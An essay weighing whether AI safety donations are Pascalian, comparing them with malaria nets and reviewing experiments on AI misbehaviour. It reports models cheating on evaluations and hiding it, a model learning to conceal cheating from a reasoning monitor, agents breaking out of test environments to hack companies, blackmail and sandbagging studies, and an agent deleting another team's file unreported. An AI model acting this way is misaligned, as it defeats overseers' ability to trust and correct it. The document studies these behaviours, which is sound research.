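Even if advanced AI is dangerous and safety work as a whole reduces the danger, one person's donation will almost certainly not be what prevents a catastrophe. Critics sometimes call such donations Pascalian, meaning they look good only because the donor multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. The name comes from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God.

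### Five dollars and a wallet

Pascal's mugging is a version of this argument with a finite payoff. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but its probability is not small enough to offset the number of deaths, so a strict expected value calculation favours paying. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would let far-fetched threats dominate all its decisions. He didn't think he should pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the argument.

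Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal answers that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe. That defence fails once the mugger claims magic powers that can produce any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

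1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 expected happy days

In "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal hands his wallet to a stranger who promises him an enormous reward. He could have replied that some other stranger might reward him even more for keeping it. If he has no reason to think one reward more likely than the other, the two possibilities cancel out. The same argument counts against donating to AI safety only if the donor has no more reason to expect the donation to help than to do harm.

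In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. The argument about 10^52 future people that Dylan Matthews heard in 2015 has much the same structure.

### Thornley's coin

Supporters of AI safety often reply that their cause can't be a Pascal's mugging because the danger is large. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, which is far above 1 in 10 quadrillion.

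The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that this reply uses the wrong probability. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that the stranger can do this, but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, the stranger points out that the chance of hell is 50%. This gives you no reason to pay, because handing over your wallet will almost certainly not affect the coin.

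The relevant probability for a donor is the chance that the donation will change the outcome. The size of the danger is more relevant to whether governments should act, since they could plausibly change the outcome.

Thornley believes that individuals have a large enough chance, because nearly anyone is linked by acquaintance to presidents and the heads of AI companies within about four steps. This is weak support, since if almost everyone is that close to power, closeness can't show that any particular person has much influence. Closeness also matters more for someone who tries to persuade people than for someone who donates.

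### What $5,000 would have to achieve

We can ask how much a donation would have to lower AI risk to do as much good as the same amount spent on malaria nets, counting only people alive today. This leaves out the vast future populations on which the most extreme arguments depend.

GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. At a round $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work has to save 200,000 of the world's eight billion people in expectation:

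200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025

AI safety work breaks even if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. At $3,500 per life, it would have to lower the chance by 0.0036 points.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen has made a deliberately conservative estimate of what the money can do. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, it assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century and supposes that $1 billion removes 1% of that risk. This falls short of breaking even, at $12,500 per life. The same 1% looks much better with the tournament's forecasts, if we treat fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction:

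| Chance of extinction from AI | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove to break even | Cost per life if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Kosonen's assumption) | 1 part in 40 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 part in 150 | $3,300 |
| 3% (AI experts) | 1 part in 1,200 | $420 |

These costs are somewhat too low, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Kosonen counts future people as well as those alive today, and on her assumptions AI safety beats nets if humanity lasts another 265 years.

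A person who gives $5,000 provides one part in 200,000 of the $1 billion. At break-even, the chance that this donation prevents extinction is:

0.000025 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 8 billion

For the $10 million grant to the mathematics institute, the equivalent figure is 1 in 4 million.

The calculation assumes that effects scale evenly with money. In practice, a small gift often changes nothing and occasionally lets an organisation hire one more person. A donor who can't tell which will happen can still use the average. Diminishing returns are a bigger problem, because AI safety funding has grown quickly and later donations may achieve less than earlier ones. If the next $5,000 lowers the risk by only a tenth as much as the average $5,000, the average $1 billion has to lower it by 0.025 points for that next donation to break even.

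### Votes, engine checks and nets

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely and sensibly act on very small chances. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Lewis doubts that any single precaution reduces the chance of a crash by more than a few millionths, or perhaps billionths.

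Voting is similar. Lewis cites an estimate that a vote in an election with *n* voters has a chance of between 1/*n* and 10/*n* of deciding the result. That chance can be worth an hour of someone's time if a better government would benefit millions of people.

| Action | Chance that it makes the difference | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One malaria net in Uganda | About 1 in 1,200 | Trials, surveys, models and judgement |
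| One vote among 10 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | Models of elections |
| One aircraft inspection | Perhaps 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1 billion | Accident records and a rough guess |
| $5,000 for AI safety, at break-even | 1 in 8 billion | The cost of saving a life with nets |

A $5,000 donation buys about 1,200 nets. If the deaths averted are independent, it has about a 63% chance of saving at least one life. A donation of the same size to AI safety, at break-even, saves as many lives on average but will almost certainly save nobody.

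Lewis suggests, as a cautious rule, that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is at least one in a million. The chance for a $5,000 donation at break-even is 8,000 times smaller than that. However, he notes that people can make almost any precaution look pointless by dividing it finely enough. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did it daily for 80 years would have about a 20% chance of being seriously injured.

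He therefore thinks it may be enough for an effort's probability to exceed one in a million under some reasonable way of dividing it up. At break-even, AI safety donations reach that probability at $40 million, about six weeks of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety.

The analogies are weaker than they look. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* criticises Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for using seatbelts to defend sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so habitually wearing a seatbelt protects against a considerable danger. At break-even, a person who gave $5,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years would still have only a 1 in 200 million chance of success.

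Votes and inspections also have known base rates. Airlines have records of millions of flights, and researchers can check models of close elections against real results. Nobody has comparable records of averted AI catastrophes. The 1 in 8 billion in the table is only the chance of success a donation would need to match nets, and the true chance could be much higher or lower.

### Ignoring the smallest chances

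Some philosophers would reject the donation even if the 1 in 8 billion estimate were exactly right. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Otherwise they may keep making sacrifices for long shots and almost certainly end up poor.

The idea is old. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, since most people give that no thought. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen reports that Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks that reasonable people can choose different thresholds. The choice matters enormously to a donor:

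| Cut-off | Smallest AI safety donation that passes, at break-even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $4 billion |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | About $280 million |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 2 cents |

Monton's threshold rules out the offer from Bostrom's mugger, which has a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, but easily allows a $5,000 donation to AI safety. Someone can therefore reject Pascal's mugging in principle without rejecting AI safety.

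*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues against any such cut-off. Wilkinson describes a donor who could spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to save one life. The donor could instead fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this feels wrong, but he doesn't trust the feeling, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

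Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every position on tiny probabilities of enormous value has an unwelcome consequence. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with 99.9% probability, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the reward by ten and cut its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and its owner dies that night.

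Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade and timid to refuse at some point, because refusing means turning down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a timid person prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. We can split the 10% chance into a 9.9% part and a 0.1% part, then repeatedly multiply the number of lives saved in the 9.9% part by ten and reduce the number saved in the 0.1% part by one. Every step looks like a clear improvement, but after 1,000 steps we reach an option that the timid person rejected. Timidity can also make the value of saving lives here depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies.

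Recklessness has its own problems. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that it implies any chance of infinite value is better than any certain finite good, so people should apparently spend all their effort pursuing infinite value.

Simple cut-offs also depend on how people describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is one likely outcome, or a very large number of unlikely ones if each way of spending those years counts separately. Tail discounting avoids this by ignoring only the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that people who discount small probabilities may be open to money pumps, which are series of choices that lead to a sure loss. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of such discounting either brings back the extreme verdicts it was meant to prevent or makes preferences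 circular.

Tail discounting wouldn't justify refusing to pay Thornley's stranger either. Heaven and hell each have a chance of about 50%, so neither is in the tails, and paying makes heaven very slightly more likely. The cut-off would have to apply to the chance that the payment makes a difference. That version also rules out many small donations, but it can reject each donor's contribution while accepting the group's combined contribution.

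### One donor or 200,000

Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Suppose there are 200,000 of them, and each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Launching them all has about a 99.995% chance of success. But someone who applies Buffon's cut-off to each launch separately will refuse every one, and the asteroid will hit.

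The same thing happens with money. If 200,000 people each give $5,000 at break-even, each donor's chance falls far below Condorcet's cut-off. A foundation that gives the same $1 billion to the same projects has a 1 in 40,000 chance, well above the cut-off, even though the money does the same amount of good. Expected value avoids this inconsistency because the small donors' expected benefits add up to the foundation's.

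Kosonen suggests that donors should consider whether they have a reasonable chance of success as a group. A reader of the summary objects that a donor controls only one donation, so it is unclear why the effect of other people's donations should matter. This objection is fair for someone who judges each action only by its own consequences. But a donor who ignores the group's chance of success and keeps the cut-off has no answer to the asteroid case.

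Monton also argues that people should ignore long shots because they live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a very long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough for extreme bets to pay off. Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world fares, and that so many people make such decisions that even very long shots will pay off for some of them.

This reply works better for nets than for AI safety. Net donors make many nearly independent bets, and as a group they are practically certain to save lives. Voters as a group are certain to choose a government. AI donors are all betting on the same future, so their chances don't average out in the same way. At break-even, the whole $1 billion has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of making a difference. The group's work has to do much better than break even to have a substantial chance of success. For example, if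 all AI safety spending removed a tenth of a 3% extinction risk, it would have about a 1 in 330 chance of preventing extinction.

### Small odds and unknown odds

One reader of Lewis's essay proposes judging small probabilities by how well supported they are. As an electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks, but the number of people affected grows in proportion, so there is no size at which voting becomes foolish. A one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction could also be worth paying for if it came from good astronomical data, whereas Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is little more than a made-up number.

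Lewis largely agrees, but he would rather lower a shaky estimate than exclude it. Karnofsky's formula is one way to do that, and it can shrink the wildest claims the most.

For AI safety, the reduction may have to be large. Another reader describes estimating the value of a year of safety research from five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and each input could easily be ten times too high or too low, the product could easily be about 170 times too high or too low.

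Such errors tend to make donors too optimistic on average. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, shows that the average guess can be too high even when guesses are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If the true chance is 1 in 8 billion, and three donors guess 1 in 80 million, 1 in 8 billion and 1 in 800 billion, their average guess is about 34 times the truth. This is because the high guess raises the average far more than the low guess reduces it.

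Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round them down to zero. No evidence could directly distinguish a 1 in 8 billion chance from a 1 in 800 billion chance, but a donor can calculate such a small probability from a larger one. If there were good evidence that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, and effects scaled evenly, dividing by 200,000 would give a reasonable estimate for a $5,000 donation. That estimate would be only as reliable as the 1 in 1,000 figure and the assumption of even scaling.

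The remaining objection is therefore about evidence. Nobody has shown that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, or even that it lowers the risk at all. If the true reduction is 1 in 4 million, saving a life through AI safety costs $500,000, a hundred times as much as with nets. A mugger could offset a lower probability by promising a larger reward, but for a donor who counts only people alive today, the stakes can't exceed eight billion lives.

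## Experiments on AI models

Researchers have measured a good deal about how today's AI models misbehave and how to change that. To see how much these results help a donor, we can arrange the claims they might support as a ladder, from the easiest to test to the hardest. All but the last have an equivalent for malaria nets:

| Claim | Equivalent for malaria nets |
|---|---|
| 1. A bad behaviour occurs in an AI model | Local mosquitoes carry malaria |
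| 2. A remedy reduces it in tests | Treated nets kill mosquitoes in a laboratory |
| 3. The reduction holds in stronger models and in real use | Nets still work in homes and against resistant mosquitoes |
| 4. Real harms fall | Fewer children die |
| 5. A catastrophe becomes less likely | None |

Evidence for one step in an argument doesn't establish the next step. Chlorine kills germs in water, for example, but the dispensers that GiveWell funded in Uganda and Malawi had far fewer users than expected. Several trials of mosquito nets counted deaths directly, so donors don't have to infer the nets' benefit from experiments on mosquitoes.

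### Do models cheat?

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, is one of the best-studied kinds of misbehaviour. A model cheats when it gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the institute's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the testing software for answers.

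In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

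| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures are strong evidence that models cheat and that some cheat far more than others, but weaker evidence about remedies, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Comparing them is like comparing child deaths in countries with and without bed nets, when those countries differ in other ways too. OpenAI's low rates suggest that something the company does reduces cheating, but the table can't show what it is.

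Detecting cheating is also difficult, since human inspectors and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting known opportunities to cheat in each task, so software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark also tests whether instructions against cheating prevent tricks that the instructions don't mention.

### Lessons from ape language

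Researchers can easily read too much into a model's misbehaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

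Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a simpler explanation. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that a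 model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that researchers describe results in terms of human motives. For example, a study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might just have been bad moves. They accept the study's main result for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They take the risk of scheming seriously, and say this is why they want better experiments.

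### Changing one sentence

More recent work meets some of these standards. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure.

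In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. What they read made a huge difference:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team with an empty record, without that sentence | 6% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
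| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Vaid also tested warnings as a remedy. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

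Experiments on AI models can be this precise because copies of a model start out identical, so a researcher can change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Villages in a field trial always differ, and assigning them at random evens out the differences only on average. A model's answers still vary by chance, but repeating a run costs very little.

But unlike 20,111 people, the 20,111 agents were copies of a few models working on a few programming problems, so additional runs make the results more precise for those models and problems but add little evidence about others. When Vaid linked agents in networks of 256, the share that cheated reached 30% on one problem. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

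The ranking of models can also change between experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, and the same model cheated in 4.1% of runs in different scenarios run by Gray Swan. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, whereas Vaid found the opposite.

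### Why results may not carry over

Models may behave differently in tests, which threatens external validity. When researchers show models a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, the models do much better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove a model recognises a test while taking it. If models do recognise tests as they take them, a remedy could look effective because the model behaves well only during tests.

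Training can also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Vaid describes an experiment from 2025 in which researchers used a second AI system to monitor a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat. This worked until they started penalising the model during training for what the monitor found. The model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A researcher who looked only at the monitor's reports would have thought the problem was shrinking.

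Many scenarios are also artificial. Each of Vaid's problems contained a test that honest code could not pass, which is presumably rarer in ordinary work. Gray Swan's scenarios look more like everyday tasks, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on such tasks is a sign of trouble when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

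Finally, AI systems change quickly. Developers may replace a model within months, whereas donors can still learn from bed net trials that ended more than 20 years ago. Rerunning the same test on each new release, as Gray Swan does, partly solves this, but it can't cover models that don't exist yet.

### Reducing ten failures in small models

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed AI risk mitigations from 13 policy and technical frameworks and sorted them into groups, but did not test whether any of them work.

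Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested many training methods. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, cheating, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature and repeatedly proposing a way to train a small model and having the result scored. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip.

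The score was the share of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time and training raised this to 80%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it made no progress on one benchmark, even if it closed half the gap on the others.

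For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the agents developed on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits using multi-turn conversations, the trained models misbehaved less in almost every comparison. These results are evidence that the methods work in tests, and limited evidence that they work in stronger models.

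The improvements were far from complete in at least one case, sycophancy, where the full system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven failures for which people proposed something, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. The comparison was uneven because only the agents could learn from their scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so the top score is probably partly luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

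The system was meant to fix cheating, but Chen and colleagues found that its agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. None of these attempts became a reported method.

The test closest to real use involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, a somewhat less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's audit score to 65%. The released version, after the company's full training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks or appear in customers' use of the model.

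### Safety scores that rise anyway

When a safety score rises, a donor needs to know whether it would have risen without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They derived the single scale that best captured the differences in the models' scores, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with this scale.

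Two common measures of alignment correlated closely with models' general ability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI system grades, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67% with one another, so by this measure the alignment scores were hardly different from another ability test. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

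This is a strong objection to crediting safety grants with better scores on such benchmarks, but it applies less to the newer research on cheating. CyberScoop reports that UK AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training methods. However, the study's five models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem more convincingly by comparing trained and untrained copies of the same model, so general progress in AI can't explain the difference. This research doesn't settle whether donors' money produced the results.

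### Problems without a score

Automated research does well when a benchmark can measure which method is better. Many safety questions have no such benchmark, including whether a plan for controlling a much more capable system is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that even without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system.

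One benchmark suggests that current models are poor judges of safety research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, so an agent that rarely cheats can still be a bad judge of research.

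Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. If it succeeded completely, people could check a model's aims without relying on its behaviour in tests. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Being in use puts the monitors ahead of most remedies, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm.

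### A randomized trial of AI help in biology

Some AI dangers depend on what people do with a model, and researchers can study those with an ordinary randomized trial. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which raises the fear that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

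Four of the 77 people with access to AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI developers' safety filters were switched off, so they can't explain the result.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added afterwards, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

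This trial measures the size of a problem and does not test a remedy, so it belongs at the bottom of the ladder even though it is the only one of these studies designed like a net trial. It gives donors a reason to lower their estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped amateurs. It is a weak guide to more experienced users or to later models, two of which came out before the eight weeks were over. The trial also illustrates how poorly a model's test scores can predict its effect on what people achieve.

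### Misbehaviour outside planned experiments

Events in 2026 countered a common criticism of the experiments, that models misbehave only in contrived scenarios. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got online from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes unauthorised actions on the internet during a British safety evaluation in August. The agents were under evaluation or in internal use, but they reached real systems.

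METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and used some form of deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 reports that users posted online. Nobody has verified them, and an AI system sorted them by type. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm.

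These cases make it very hard to argue that agents never act against people's wishes outside planned experiments. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many tasks were completed without incident. They also provide little evidence about remedies. Reports might fall next year because training had improved, because users had stopped reporting problems, or because agents had become better at hiding them. Reports might also rise just because more people were using agents. Some of the 2026 incidents happened despite safeguards, so they are better evidence that particular safeguards failed than that any remedy works.

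### How far up the ladder the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that current models misbehave, and good evidence that training and warnings can reduce some kinds of misbehaviour in tests. The evidence on whether these reductions last in stronger models is partial. Chen and colleagues found that they lasted in models up to 4.7 times as large, but the gap between those models and the systems people fear may be much wider. None of these studies measured a fall in real harm, and none could measure a change in the chance of a catastrophe.

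AI developers could test whether a safety measure reduces real harm. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends with an agent doing serious damage, and a new monitor halves that rate. A company could switch the monitor on for a random half of its users and compare the two groups. If sessions are independent, it would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large developer could reach that number quickly. Someone independent of the company would have to count the damage, for the same reason that GiveWell needed outside surveys of the water dispensers. For harms common enough to count, the result would be the closest AI safety has to the count of deaths in the net trials.

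## Evidence that AI safety grants change outcomes

AI safety grants mostly pay for people, through research salaries, training fellowships, events and careers advice. Funders and programmes count the papers these people write, the jobs they get and the career changes they make. For policy work, they look at adoption. METR, for example, tracks which elements recur in AI companies' published safety policies. It is much harder to tell how many of these results would have happened without the grant. Even if a company showed in a trial that a monitor prevents harm, the trial wouldn't show whether a donor's money contributed to the monitor.

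### What training programmes know about their alumni

MATS is a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The share of all alumni doing alignment research could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

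MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines a weak claim with a strong one. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. Thirty percent of alumni would have come without any stipend, and people that keen on the subject might well have found another way into it.

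In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked how the programme had helped. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times and a stronger résumé 30 times. New skills can add to the field's research, but a stronger résumé may only affect which of two equally good applicants gets a job. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

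The most careful published estimate of counterfactual impact is for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) of Arb Research looked up 101 participants and found that 21 had published on AI after the camp but not before. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience, so they had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. The most cautious estimate assumes it was pivotal for only those four of all 249 participants.

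The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. With 100 participants a year, each way of counting gives a very different cost:

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Plausibly changed direction | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
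| Called the camp pivotal, with non-respondents counted as "no" | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

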